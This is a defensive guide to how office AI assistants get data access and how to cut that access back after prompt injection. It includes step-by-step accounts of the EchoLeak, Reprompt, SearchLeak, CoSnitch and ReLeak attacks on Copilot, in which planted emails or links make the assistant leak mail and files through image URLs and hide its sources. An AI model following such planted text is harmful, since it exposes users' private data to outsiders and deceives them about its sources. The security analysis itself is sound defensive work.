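# Reducing an AI assistant's permissions after it has been manipulated into reading sensitive data

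## How an AI assistant gets access to data, and how planted text misuses it

An AI assistant for office work combines a large language model, which produces text in response to text, with software that can retrieve information and carry out operations. The model alone has no access to a company's mail or files. Products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude get access when a user or an administrator connects them to mailboxes, file storage, customer databases or ticket systems. Each connection requires a permission that somebody has approved, and many of these permissions last until somebody withdraws them.

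The connections also create a security problem. An assistant that reads incoming mail reads text written by strangers, who can include instructions in it. *Prompt injection* is text placed in content an assistant reads, which the assistant then follows as if it were an instruction. A successful injection can make the assistant fetch confidential material and pass it on. How much it can fetch depends on its *reach*, which is everything the assistant could read or do with the permissions it holds at that time. Fixing the flaw that let the text through does not reduce the assistant's reach. The organisation that approved the permissions usually has to do that separately.

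### Consent, scopes and tokens

Most assistants get their access through OAuth, a standard that lets one application use data held in another without handling the user's password. OpenAI's *Google Drive app and setup in ChatGPT* describes a typical case. The user selects Google Drive inside ChatGPT, signs in to a Google account, reviews the permissions Google lists, approves them and returns to ChatGPT. The approval page, called the consent screen, names the application and its publisher and lists what the application would be allowed to do.

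The lines on that screen describe *scopes*, which are named permissions attached to a credential, such as "read mail". Microsoft also calls them permissions and writes them as short strings, such as Calendars.Read. Some scopes are narrow, while others cover a lot of data. For example, ChatGPT used to have a feature that copied a Google Drive into a searchable index, and to allow this, users had to tick "See and download all your Google Drive files".

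Approval creates a *grant*, a record that gives an application a set of scopes. The grant remains after the conversation in which the user approved it ends. At the next sign-in, the platform checks for existing consent and skips the prompt if it finds it. On Microsoft's platform, an application can also ask in a single request for everything a user has already approved for a given service. The credential it receives then includes all of those scopes, regardless of which scopes the developer currently registers for the application. New credentials can therefore still include a scope that someone approved for a discontinued feature.

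Those credentials are tokens. The application sends an *access token* with each request and uses a *refresh token* to obtain a new access token when the old one expires. On Microsoft's platform, an access token typically lasts about an hour and a refresh token 90 days. Few users will recognise the refresh token on Microsoft's consent screen, where it appears as "Maintain access to data you have given it access to". It lets the assistant keep reading data without asking the user to sign in again.

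### Acting for one person or for the whole organisation

Two permissions with the same name can grant very different access. Microsoft gives the example of Files.Read.All. As a *delegated permission*, it lets an application act as a signed-in user and read only the files that user can open. As an *application permission*, it belongs to the application itself, which can read any file in the organisation with no user present. Only an administrator can approve this version. Users can approve many delegated permissions themselves, but the more powerful ones also need an administrator's approval.

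Delegated permission limits an assistant to what the user can open. People tend to overestimate how much this protects, because in a company where half the folders are open to everyone, each user can open a lot. An administrator can also approve a delegated permission for all users at once, so most staff never see a consent screen. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes such an arrangement for Claude, in which an administrator authorises a connection once, employees inherit it through their groups, and it is live at their first login. Employees who are later asked whether they connected the assistant to their files may therefore truthfully say they did not.

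An assistant connects to some systems through a *service account*, an account used by software rather than by a person. An administrator creates the account, gives it rights in the system and gives the assistant its password or key. If everybody's requests pass through one shared account, the system checks that account's rights, not those of the person who typed the question. The system's log may show only the account's name.

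### Connectors, tools and indexes

A *connector* lets an assistant read from or act in another service. A *tool* is one operation that the connector lets the assistant call, such as "search mail" or "delete file". Many connectors now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking assistants to other software. An MCP server is a program that makes a service available to assistants. By July 2026, Anthropic's directory for Claude listed over 950 MCP servers.

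The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how a web-based connector obtains its token. The client, which is the assistant's side of the connection, first sends a request without a token. The server refuses the request and directs the client to an authorization server, the system that signs users in and issues tokens. The reply should also name the scopes that the operation needs. The client then opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser. Once the user approves, the client receives a code and exchanges it for an access token, sometimes with a refresh token. It then resends the request with the access token attached.

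Two rules in that specification affect a later cleanup. If the server refuses a request without naming the scopes it needs, the client requests every scope the server advertises. Under the specification, that list should be minimal, but each server's developer writes it. When a later operation needs more scopes, the client requests them together with those it requested earlier, so that users don't have to approve the same access twice. Connectors therefore tend to accumulate scopes as people find new uses for them. MCP also makes authorization optional, and a server running on a user's machine gets credentials, such as a stored key, from its environment, so such a connector may have no consent screen.

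A connector's settings are often split between two systems, each with its own administrator. For Google Drive in ChatGPT, a ChatGPT administrator decides which operations the assistant may use, while a Google Workspace administrator decides which scopes the application may hold. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* treats provider approval, scopes and action settings as separate checks. It warns that changing the policy on future actions does not remove consent already given at the provider, so the grant remains even after someone disables new operations in the assistant's console.

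Some connectors read the source live, when the user asks a question. Others rely on a *synced index*, a searchable copy of the source's content kept by the assistant's provider or by the organisation. Microsoft offers synced connectors, which copy outside content into its own index, and is previewing "federated" ones, which fetch it live through MCP. OpenAI used to offer an index that an administrator could set up for a whole company. According to OpenAI's *Google Drive app with sync*, the administrator created a Google service account with read-only access to the organisation's Drive, and ChatGPT then copied the files and the record of who could open them. In October 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was retiring these administrator-managed indexes and pointed customers to live connectors. A company that still has an index has to account for both that second copy of its data and the connection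 that fills it.

### From a question to a returned file

Suppose an employee asks, "Which delivery dates did we agree with the supplier?" With a live connector and a delegated permission, the request travels like this:

1. The assistant's software sends the question to the model, together with descriptions of the tools available, among them "search files" and "read file".
2. The model produces a structured request to call "search files" with suitable search words.
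3. The software around the model, which holds the access token, sends that call through the connector.
4. The file service checks that the token is valid, that its scopes cover the operation and that this employee can open the files in question. It returns the matches.
5. The model calls "read file" on the likeliest match, and the file service runs the same checks again.
6. The software adds the file's text to the model's input, next to the question, and the model writes its answer or calls another tool.

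Copilot does part of this in a different order. According to Microsoft, Copilot searches the organisation's data and its index before it calls the model. It adds what it finds to the user's prompt, sends that to the model, and processes the reply before returning it. The index covers the whole organisation, but users get results only from content they can already open.

The checks in steps 4 and 5 establish who holds the token and what that person may open, but not whether the model made the call because of the employee's question or because of a sentence in somebody else's email. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, relate this to the "confused deputy", an old computer security problem in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. With an assistant, the person who asks, the model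 that picks the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the call can all be separate. A mailbox makes the problem worse because the assistant has permission to read it and outsiders can put text in it.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, showed how this could go wrong in Microsoft 365 Copilot. They named the attack EchoLeak and reported it privately to Microsoft. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the researchers' own account.

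The attack began with an ordinary-looking email from outside the company. Microsoft ran a filter meant to catch prompt injections before they reached the model. The email got past the filter because its instructions read as if they were meant for the human recipient and it never mentioned an AI or Copilot.

Copilot searches the user's mailbox, files, internal sites and chat history for material relevant to each question. To make the search more likely to find their email, the researchers wrote a long message with sections on everyday subjects such as onboarding and leave. When the employee later asked Copilot about one of these subjects, the search could find the email, even if the employee had never opened it, and put it into the same prompt as the company's private material.

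The planted text instructed the model to take the most sensitive information in its context and put it in a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot normally removed external links from its answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them. The link was written as an image, so the browser would fetch it without a click. The browser could load images only from approved sites, so the researchers routed the request, which contained the stolen text, through an approved Microsoft Teams service. The email also instructed Copilot not to mention the email as a source.

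According to Ravia, anything in the model's input could have leaked this way, including the chat history and any files Copilot had fetched. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and that customers did not need to take any action. EchoLeak was therefore a demonstration against a real product, with no known victims.

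*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public material, dates the full repair on Microsoft's servers to May 2025, a month before the public disclosure. The changes it mentions include removing the troublesome link and image formats from incoming outside content and, reportedly, adding options to keep outside messages out of some of Copilot's work. These measures affect what planted text can get into the model and what can get out.

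Microsoft's repair did not change what Copilot was permitted to read. In July 2024, before the flaw was discovered, Microsoft's rule was that Copilot shows only data that the user has at least permission to view. The same rule appears in Microsoft's documentation after the repair and in the August 2026 guidance summarised in Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain*. An employee whose account could open the payroll folder before May 2025 could still bring it into Copilot afterwards, and an attacker could do the same by exploiting another flaw. Researchers later found further injection flaws in Copilot products.

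Ravia writes that, as far as Aim Labs knew, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. But the customer's own permissions largely determined how much data was at stake, because, as Reddy and Gujral write, "the AI can only exfiltrate what it can see."

### Three conditions for data theft

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, lists three things that together leave an assistant open to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and an ability to communicate externally that could carry data out (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025). In EchoLeak, the private data were the employee's mail and files, the untrusted content was the email, and the external communication was the image request.

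Planted text can manipulate an AI assistant because questions, files and emails all reach the model as one sequence of text, and the model cannot reliably weight an instruction according to its source. Ravia proposed the name "LLM scope violation" for cases where outside text makes a model draw on inside data ("scope" here is unrelated to OAuth scopes). Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a short comment that shares its title with Ravia's report, did not think these cases were new enough to need their own name. The name makes little difference to a cleanup, because in both accounts a stranger's text directs how an insider's access is used.

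Willison counts seventeen reports of such attacks on commercial products between April 2023 and June 2025. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could be sent out. This is a sensible emergency repair, but it leaves two of the three conditions in place. Such routes are also hard to count, because any tool that can load an image, call another service or offer the user a link can provide one. Filters that try to recognise planted text help, but Willison regards a product that stops 95% of attacks as a failure by the standards of web security, since an attacker can keep rephrasing. OpenAI likewise acknowledges in its guidance to administrators that its safeguards do not eliminate the risk.

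Of the three conditions, customers usually have the most control over access to private data, which they can limit through scopes, folder permissions and indexes. The three conditions describe only theft. An assistant with a "delete file" tool can also do damage on a stranger's instructions without sending any data out.

### A manipulated assistant and a stolen credential

In EchoLeak, the attacker could only send email and never held a password or token; those credentials stayed with Copilot and the employee. An attack of this sort works only while the assistant keeps reading the planted text and acting on it, so the attacker can't read anything more once the assistant is disconnected.

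An attacker who has a credential doesn't need the assistant. Services generally accept an access token from whoever presents it, so a thief can call the file service directly. Filters around the model, limits on its tools and prompts that ask the user to confirm don't stop these calls. *Revocation*, which makes a credential or grant invalid, does help, as does *rotation*, which replaces a secret with a new one and invalidates the old one. A stolen token tends to work in few places, because the MCP specification requires a server to reject any token issued for a different server. A stolen password can work on any other service where its owner used it.

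An attacker can steal credentials by manipulating an assistant into reading a secret and passing it on. Passwords and keys turn up in spreadsheets, support tickets and old mail threads, which an assistant may have permission to search. Willison gives an invented example in which an email asks the assistant to forward its owner's password-reset messages to the sender and then delete them from the inbox. If the assistant complies, the attacker can set a new password and sign in to an account that was never connected to the assistant. Revoking the assistant's permissions does not end the attacker's access to that account, so the contents of the files the assistant read matter as much as their number.

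### An invented company

Ostrey is a fictional distributor of machine parts, with figures invented to put numbers on each step of a cleanup. It has 400 staff and an assistant for mail and files, which uses three kinds of access.

| Access | Whose rights apply | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| 260 individual user grants | The employee who approved the grant | Mail and files that this employee can open |
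| One synced index, managed by an administrator | Those of the connection that fills it, when it copies | A searchable copy of the company's shared files |
| One shared service account | The account's own | The ticket system, whoever asks |

The other 140 employees never connected the assistant to anything. It can still reach their work, because the index includes the shared files they write and the service account can read the tickets they answer.

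An employee in the finance team asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail. One message from outside the company contains planted instructions, which the assistant follows by reading a finance folder. The employee is allowed to open that folder, so the file service handles the request as normal. The attacker has no Ostrey credential at this point, but could have one a minute later if the folder contains a password or key and the assistant finds a way to send it out.

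## What happened where the cleanup was incomplete

Ostrey now has to decide how much of its assistant's access to withdraw and which passwords to replace. Other companies have faced similar decisions after a theft. Some did nearly all of the cleanup but lost data through the part they left undone. Others kept access that no longer served a purpose or that they did not know existed. The best-documented cases, from 2023 to 2026, began with stolen credentials rather than a manipulated assistant, which limits what Ostrey can learn from them. But the published timelines show which access survived and how intruders used it.

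### Cloudflare: four credentials out of thousands

Cloudflare runs a network that delivers and protects websites. In October 2023 an intruder broke into Okta, a company that manages sign-ins for other businesses, and obtained thousands of Cloudflare's credentials. Cloudflare meant to rotate them all, but its staff missed four. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, Cloudflare's own account, list them:

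- a token for Moveworks, a company whose AI assistant handles employees' support requests, which gave remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian software (its wiki and bug tracker)
- a service account for Smartsheet, a planning application, with administrator rights in the bug tracker
- a service account for the system that stores Cloudflare's source code
- a service account for an Amazon cloud environment that held no customer data

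Staff had skipped all four because they mistakenly believed nobody used them. Lack of use would have been a poor reason anyway, because a service accepts a valid credential however long it has been idle, and revoking an unused one doesn't interrupt anybody's work.

The intruder began testing the credentials on 14 November, almost four weeks after the theft. The next day they used the Moveworks token to pass Cloudflare's gateway and the Smartsheet account to enter the wiki and the bug tracker. They searched the wiki for words such as "secret" and "token", and opened 202 of its 194,100 pages and 36 of about two million tickets. Some of those tickets covered secret rotation and Cloudflare's response to the Okta theft, the cleanup that had missed these credentials.

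On 16 November the intruder used the Smartsheet account to create a new Atlassian account that looked like an ordinary employee's. If Cloudflare had disabled the Smartsheet account then, the intruder could have kept using the new one. On 22 November the intruder installed Sliver, a remote-control program, on the Atlassian server. Over the next day they viewed 120 code repositories and packed 76 of them for download. Cloudflare could not confirm whether those 76 had left its systems, so it treated them as stolen.

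An automated alert reached the security team at 16:00 on 23 November. The team disabled the Smartsheet account, the intruder's original way in, 35 minutes later, but took another 48 minutes to find and disable the account the intruder had created. Sliver stayed on the server until the following day.

Cloudflare then rotated all of its production credentials, more than 5,000. This was part of the response to the second intrusion, though some retellings confuse it with the October rotation that missed four credentials. The company also examined 4,893 systems for traces of the intruder and reinstalled every machine in its global network. A large part of its technical staff worked on this from 27 November, and the immediate effort ended on 5 January. Revoking the four missed credentials in October would have made this work unnecessary. Most of it was a precaution, since according to Prince and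 his co-authors the intruder never reached customer data or the global network.

### Salesloft Drift and Gainsight: secrets inside the stolen data

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to turn visitors' enquiries into sales leads. Its maker, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected Drift to customers' accounts at Salesforce, which hosts customer databases. From 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August, an intruder used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Google's advisory on the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), judges that the intruder mainly wanted credentials. After copying the data, the intruder searched it for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service.

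On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of the Drift application's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. This closed the route the intruder had been using, but Drift also connected to other services. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that the intruder had stolen valid tokens for hundreds of them, including Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

Customers learned late how many of their Drift connections were at risk. On 20 August, Salesloft asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would invalidate the existing tokens, but did not mention that any had been stolen. On 26 August, Google relayed Salesloft's view that customers without a Salesforce connection were unaffected. Google withdrew this two days later because its investigators had found that on 9 August the intruder used tokens for another product, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number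 of Google Workspace accounts. It now advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. A customer who did only what Salesloft asked on 20 August would have left Drift's other connections unchanged for eight days.

Revoking a token also does nothing about data that an intruder has already copied. If that data includes a password an employee pasted into a support case, the intruder can use the password until someone changes it. Larsen and colleagues therefore told affected companies to search their Salesforce records for passwords and keys, replace any they found, and check whether anyone had used them.

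Three months later Salesforce reported "unusual activity" involving applications from Gainsight, which makes customer-management software. According to TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* (2025), Salesforce confirmed that the applications may have allowed unauthorised access to some customers' data. Salesforce revoked all their active tokens and temporarily removed the applications from its marketplace. It found no sign of a flaw in its own platform and attributed the activity to the applications' external connection.

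The evidence linking the two incidents comes from the attackers. A criminal group called ShinyHunters told the news site BleepingComputer that it had entered Gainsight with secrets stolen from Salesloft. TechRadar writes that Gainsight "confirmed that attack" and the loss of contact details, licensing information and support cases, but it is unclear which of the two attacks Gainsight meant. In September, Austin Larsen of Google had told KrebsOnSecurity that there was no compelling evidence tying ShinyHunters to the Salesloft theft. The group's claim is plausible because the Salesloft intruder was looking for reusable secrets, but it is unproven. Searching copied data for passwords is justified even if the claim is false, because Google's investigators had already seen the intruder targeting them.

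### Trivy: secrets replaced over several days

Trivy is a free program, maintained by Aqua Security, that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Many developers run it automatically whenever they build software, on machines that also hold passwords and keys. In late February 2026, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in the project's automation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and stole a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed this on 1 March and rotated its credentials. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes that rotation as "not fully comprehensive". Some credentials stayed valid, and the attackers used them to keep their access.

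The public vulnerability record, which the security company Mondoo reproduces, suggests how this may have happened. The team did not revoke all the old credentials at the same moment, and the rotation took a few days. An attacker can take advantage of such a gap as follows:

1. The attacker holds an old token that still works and can read the place where the project keeps its secrets.
2. The team creates a new secret and stores it there.
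3. The attacker uses the old token to read the new secret.
4. The team revokes the old token, and the attacker continues with the new secret.

To the team, every item on the list then looks finished. According to the record, the attacker only "could have" done this, and Aqua Security's explanation doesn't depend on it, since a credential that nobody replaced would have been enough. But any rotation carries this risk if an old credential can still read the new ones.

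On 19 March the attackers used the access they had kept to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels of one Trivy component, and all seven labels of another, to malicious code. They also used the project's service account to publish a malicious release of Trivy. Developers who had changed nothing now ran a program that collected their passwords and keys before running the normal scan, so the results looked as expected. The Trivy team contained the attack about three hours after it began.

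That containment also failed. On 22 March the attackers published two more malicious versions and made some of Aqua Security's internal repositories public, and the company concluded that they had regained access. Two days later it was still revoking and rotating credentials across all its environments. Aqua Security found no sign that its commercial products, which it builds separately, were affected. Microsoft (2026) found that the same campaign reached other projects in the following days, including LiteLLM, a library for calling language models. Everyone who had run the malicious code then had to do their own cleanup, covering every secret on the machine that ran it.

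### Klue: a credential for an abandoned prototype

Klue sells information about business competitors, and its product connects to customers' sales databases. On 11 June 2026, an attacker got into Klue's systems with a credential that the company had created for a prototype integration and never removed. Huntress, a security company that was itself a victim, reported this detail, and Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) repeats it. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, identifies it as a service account credential in its *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026).

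The attacker used this one credential to reach the OAuth tokens that Klue held for its customers, which connected Klue to Salesforce, SharePoint, Google Drive, Slack and several other services. Klue noticed unusual connections on 12 June and removed its Salesforce access that day. On 13 June it revoked the OAuth credentials of all its customers. This was fast compared with the other cases, but the attacker had already copied data with automated scripts. Extortion emails with a 48-hour deadline began to arrive on 16 June. According to FINRA, more than a dozen organisations confirmed that they were affected, including the security companies LastPass, Snyk and Recorded Future.

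Klue left a prototype's credential in place after the prototype ended. It was closing down an ordinary project, not cleaning up after an earlier attack. Prototypes rarely have a formal end, and the people who built one may be the only ones who know what it could access. A company that tries three AI assistants and keeps one can easily be left with credentials for the other two.

### Vercel and Context.ai: an employee's own grant

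Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. One of its employees had connected a work Google account to an office assistant from the AI company Context.ai. Vercel had not bought the assistant, which was a self-serve consumer product, but the employee's approval gave Context.ai a working token for a Vercel account.

Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) traces the attack to about February 2026, when malware on a Context.ai employee's computer stole their credentials. In March the attacker entered Context.ai's Amazon cloud environment, copied its users' OAuth tokens, and used one to open a Vercel employee's Google Workspace account. The attacker then moved into Vercel's internal systems, by a method Vercel has not disclosed, and read settings from a limited number of customers' projects. Such settings often include passwords and keys for databases, payment services and AI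 models, and the attacker could read the settings that customers had not marked as sensitive.

Context.ai had noticed the intruder in its Amazon environment and stopped the access in March, but it did not discover that tokens had been stolen until Vercel investigated its own breach. Context.ai's systems were secure again while the stolen tokens still worked at Google. The Vercel employee could not have fixed this by changing a password, because OAuth tokens typically keep working afterward.

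The extent of the damage became clear only gradually. Trend Micro first reported a much longer timeline and wider exposure, then corrected both. Vercel later found a "small number" of additional compromised accounts, according to TechNadu's *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach*, and warned that the theft might affect hundreds of Context.ai users at many organisations. A seller on a criminal forum offered what he described as Vercel's source code and about 580 employee records. Nobody has confirmed that claim, and the confirmed attack can be explained without it.

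Vercel could not have prevented the theft at Context.ai, but it could have revoked the grant beforehand if someone had found it and judged it unnecessary. Google Workspace recorded the approval, along with those for every other application employees had connected. Searching contracts and invoices would not have turned it up.

### Copilot after EchoLeak

Since EchoLeak, researchers have published four more sets of flaws in products called Copilot. Copilot Personal is a consumer product, while Microsoft 365 Copilot works with an organisation's mail and files.

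| Flaw and date of disclosure | Product | What the victim does | Data in reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asks Copilot an ordinary question | The user's mail, files and chat history |
| Reprompt, January 2026 | Copilot Personal | Clicks a link | Name, location, recently opened files, past conversations |
| SearchLeak, June 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Clicks a link | Mail, calendar, SharePoint and OneDrive files that the user can open |
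| CoSnitch, August 2026 | Copilot Personal | Clicks a link | Any Gmail, Google Drive, calendar or OneDrive account the user has connected |
| ReLeak, December 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asks Copilot an ordinary question | Work mail, chats and files |

In Reprompt and SearchLeak, unlike in EchoLeak, the attacker's text arrives in a web address. A web address for Copilot can include a question, which Copilot answers when the page opens. Researchers at the security company Varonis put their own instructions there. In Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026), a safeguard removed a secret test phrase from Copilot's first outgoing request, so the researchers told Copilot to do everything twice, and the second request kept the phrase. The attacker's server could then send further instructions, even after the victim had closed the tab. Microsoft patched this in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *How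 ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). Microsoft 365 Copilot customers were not affected.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that used the same entry point, a link, in the Copilot product that companies use. The link contains instructions for Copilot to search the victim's mail and put what it finds into the address of an image. Microsoft's filter neutralised such images only after Copilot had finished its answer, and by then the browser had already requested the image. As in EchoLeak, the researchers routed the request through an approved Microsoft service, this time the search engine Bing. In their example, the stolen text was the subject line of one email. Subject lines often include security codes, which an attacker may be able to use to take over an account elsewhere.

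The Varonis researchers write that they were surprised the method worked in the enterprise product. In a third discovery, *CoSnitch* (2026), Varonis used a similar link in Copilot Personal, along with an undocumented setting that made the question run automatically. Varonis reported it in December 2025, and Microsoft finished the patches on 18 August 2026. Another link could therefore still reach a user's data in the same product for seven months after the Reprompt repair.

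*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents the newest set, three attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot that again arrive by email and need no click. The email stays in the inbox until Copilot retrieves it for an ordinary request, much as in EchoLeak. Microsoft repaired the flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). The researchers know of no real attack that used them. Varonis likewise has no evidence that anyone exploited CoSnitch, and *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, a notice from Thailand's national incident response team, ThaiCERT, classifies SearchLeak as a research demonstration.

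Like the EchoLeak repair, these repairs left employees' own access unchanged. If a company had responded to EchoLeak by limiting its payroll folder to the payroll team, SearchLeak and ReLeak would still have worked against most of its staff in 2026, but they would not have reached that folder. ThaiCERT therefore advises administrators to reassess data access permissions as well as watch for suspicious links.

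### What carries over to a manipulated assistant

None of these cases shows a company that cleaned up after a prompt injection, left the assistant's permissions unchanged and then lost data through them. The credential thefts had real victims but did not involve a manipulated assistant, and the Copilot flaws were shown only in demonstrations. The thefts also can't show how often an incomplete cleanup does no harm, because forgotten tokens that no one finds go unreported. The comparison therefore has to rest on how the attacks work.

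Rotating credentials would have protected Cloudflare, but it does little against a pure injection, in which the attacker holds no credential. If Ostrey replaced the tokens behind all 260 of its user grants, each new token would have the same scopes as the old one, and the next planted email could lead the assistant to the same finance folder. To reduce that exposure, Ostrey has to change what the tokens permit and what the employees' accounts can open.

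Rotation matters again if the assistant has passed on a password or key. Attackers look for these. The Salesloft intruder searched stolen data for secrets, and Cloudflare's intruder searched the company's wiki for them. In a test of CoSnitch, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password in plain text. If Ostrey's finance folder contains the password to a bank portal, that password poses the same problem as Cloudflare's four credentials did.

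Cleaning up in stages is usually less dangerous after an injection than it was for Trivy, because the attacker can read a replacement secret only if the assistant can. But the assistant often can, since staff email new passwords or paste them into tickets, and Ostrey's assistant reads both. The planted email may also still be in the mailbox, where it can take effect again while any connector remains on.

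Forgotten and unknown grants matter in both kinds of attack. An attacker who can only plant text can use an old connector that the assistant can still call, but not an old credential that the assistant doesn't hold, like Klue's. An employee's unapproved assistant is worse, because it may read the same mailbox and find the same planted email after the company has restricted the official assistant.

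An intruder can create access through an assistant only if the assistant can change something. Cloudflare's intruder opened an account, which an assistant that can only search and read couldn't do. An assistant with file-sharing tools could give an outsider a link to a folder, and the link would still work after the assistant lost its permissions. The CoSnitch research demonstrated an example using Copilot's memory. A web page that the user asked Copilot to summarise added the attacker's instructions to the notes Copilot keeps about that user. The instructions stayed there through password changes and session revocations until the user deleted them by hand.

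Investigators also have fewer of their usual clues when an assistant has been manipulated. After the Klue and Salesloft thefts, victims could search their logs for the attackers' internet addresses and script names. But a manipulated assistant sends its requests from its provider's normal systems with a valid token. Ostrey's file service recorded an employee's assistant opening a folder that the employee was allowed to open, so a search for strange addresses would find nothing.

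Narrow permissions limited what attackers could reach, however they got in. Some of the Klue attacker's queries failed because the account lacked permission to read the table. The stolen Drift Email tokens opened only the individual Google accounts that had been connected to Drift, not the rest of the organisation's. One of Cloudflare's four missed credentials led to an environment with nothing sensitive in it, and the intruder got no further from there. In the Copilot demonstrations, too, the attack could reach only what the user had permission to access. A company can therefore start reducing permissions before it knows whether the attacker obtained a credential.

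### Five cleanup errors

The mistakes in these cases fall into five kinds, and Ostrey could make any of them:

- Missed: staff know about a credential or a copied secret and leave it in place. Ostrey might skip the ticket system's service account because the attack came through mail.
- Staggered: staff replace secrets one at a time while the attacker can still read the new ones. Ostrey might send a new password through a mailbox that the assistant still searches.
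- Forgotten: access outlives the project that needed it. Ostrey might stop using its synced index and leave both the copy and the connection that fills it.
- Unknown to the organisation: an employee approved the access and nobody recorded it centrally. One of the 140 employees who never connected the official assistant may have connected a different one.
- Created by the intruder: a new account, sharing link or stored instruction keeps working after the original route has closed. Ostrey would find it only by checking what changed during the attack as well as what the assistant read.

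## Cutting off access in the first hours without losing the evidence

At 10:40 Ostrey's finance employee notices that the assistant opened a folder nobody asked it to open, and calls IT. Nobody yet knows whether the folder contained a password or whether anything left the company. The administrator has to cut off access before finding out, and can do so in five places, which the table lists from quickest to most thorough.

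| Where to cut | What it stops | What may keep working | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's setting for the connector | The assistant's calls through that connector | The grant and its tokens; the synced index | The feature, for everyone in the workspace |
| One user's connection | Calls through that account | The user's other accounts; shared connections | That employee's use of the connector |
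| The grant at the data provider | New tokens under that grant | Access tokens already issued | Staff must approve the assistant again |
| The application's entry in the company directory | New tokens and sign-ins, for all staff | Access tokens already issued; open sessions in the assistant | Every use of the application in the company |
| The underlying password or key | New sign-ins with that secret | Tokens that somebody obtained with it earlier | Any other software that uses the same secret |

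### The assistant's own controls

After a pure injection, the first row does the most good. It does nothing about a stolen token.

Several ChatGPT settings appear to cut off access but don't. "Disable new actions" applies only to actions that OpenAI introduces later, so an administrator has to turn off existing read and write actions separately. Some apps have no controls for individual actions, so the administrator can only remove access to the whole app. Another setting determines when ChatGPT asks for confirmation, but OpenAI notes that changing it does not disconnect the app or revoke access at the provider. This setting also doesn't apply to Workspace Agents, the automated assistants that staff build inside ChatGPT, because each agent's builder sets that agent's controls.

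Disabling the whole app is more thorough, but it may permanently delete indexed data. Ostrey's index could be the best record of what the assistant was able to find that morning, since employees will keep editing the original files. The administrator should therefore turn off the live actions first and leave the app enabled. The assistant may still answer from the index, which has separate controls. On plans with role-based controls, access to the index also depends on a user's role, so removing the app from every role should block access to the index without deleting it. The administrator can check this by using an ordinary employee's account to ask the assistant about an indexed file.

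The second row is slower and easy to get wrong. According to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, disconnecting an account stops future access through that account, but other connected accounts and administrator-managed connections can remain active. Uninstalling a plugin, the package that contains the app, can disconnect every account connected through it. Either way, someone has to do it for each employee. If Ostrey asks 260 people to disconnect and 90% do so within the hour, 26 connections will still be open.

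Some agents use a shared connection instead of employees' own. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* calls this an "agent-owned account"; it lets people run an agent without signing in to the data source themselves. Agents in Slack generally work this way because Slack can't pause a run while each user signs in, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*. Such an agent could still read the files even if all 260 employees disconnected.

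### The grant, the directory entry and the secret

The third and fourth rows take effect at the company that holds the data. The administrator has to remove the grant itself. Resetting the employee's password would not end the assistant's access, as at Vercel, and neither would turning on multi-factor authentication, according to Microsoft's *Detect and Remediate Illicit Consent Grants*. Microsoft's admin centre removes grants for one user at a time, so a script is more practical for 260 grants.

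In Google Workspace, revoking tokens and blocking an application are separate steps. 1Password's *Block third-party apps in Google Workspace* warns that an employee can approve the application again after a revocation, so the administrator also has to block it. Administrators can set this policy for the whole organisation or for individual units, and a unit's policy stays in force when someone later sets a different one for the organisation. If Ostrey had previously marked the assistant as trusted for its sales unit, a company-wide block would leave sales connected.

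Google also lets an administrator restrict a whole service, such as Drive. This revokes the tokens of every application that the administrator hasn't trusted and stops those applications from working. It would interrupt a lot of unrelated software at Ostrey, but it wouldn't affect the assistant if somebody had marked it as trusted.

Disabling the application's entry in the directory applies to every user at once, including those whose grants the administrator hasn't found. Microsoft's directory, Entra ID, also issues the tokens for Microsoft's services. If the application has no entry there, a Microsoft script can create one and disable it, which blocks the assistant before anyone in the company has approved it. But Microsoft notes that Entra ID can't end a session issued by the assistant's own website. An employee who is already signed in may still be able to chat with the assistant and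 search its index.

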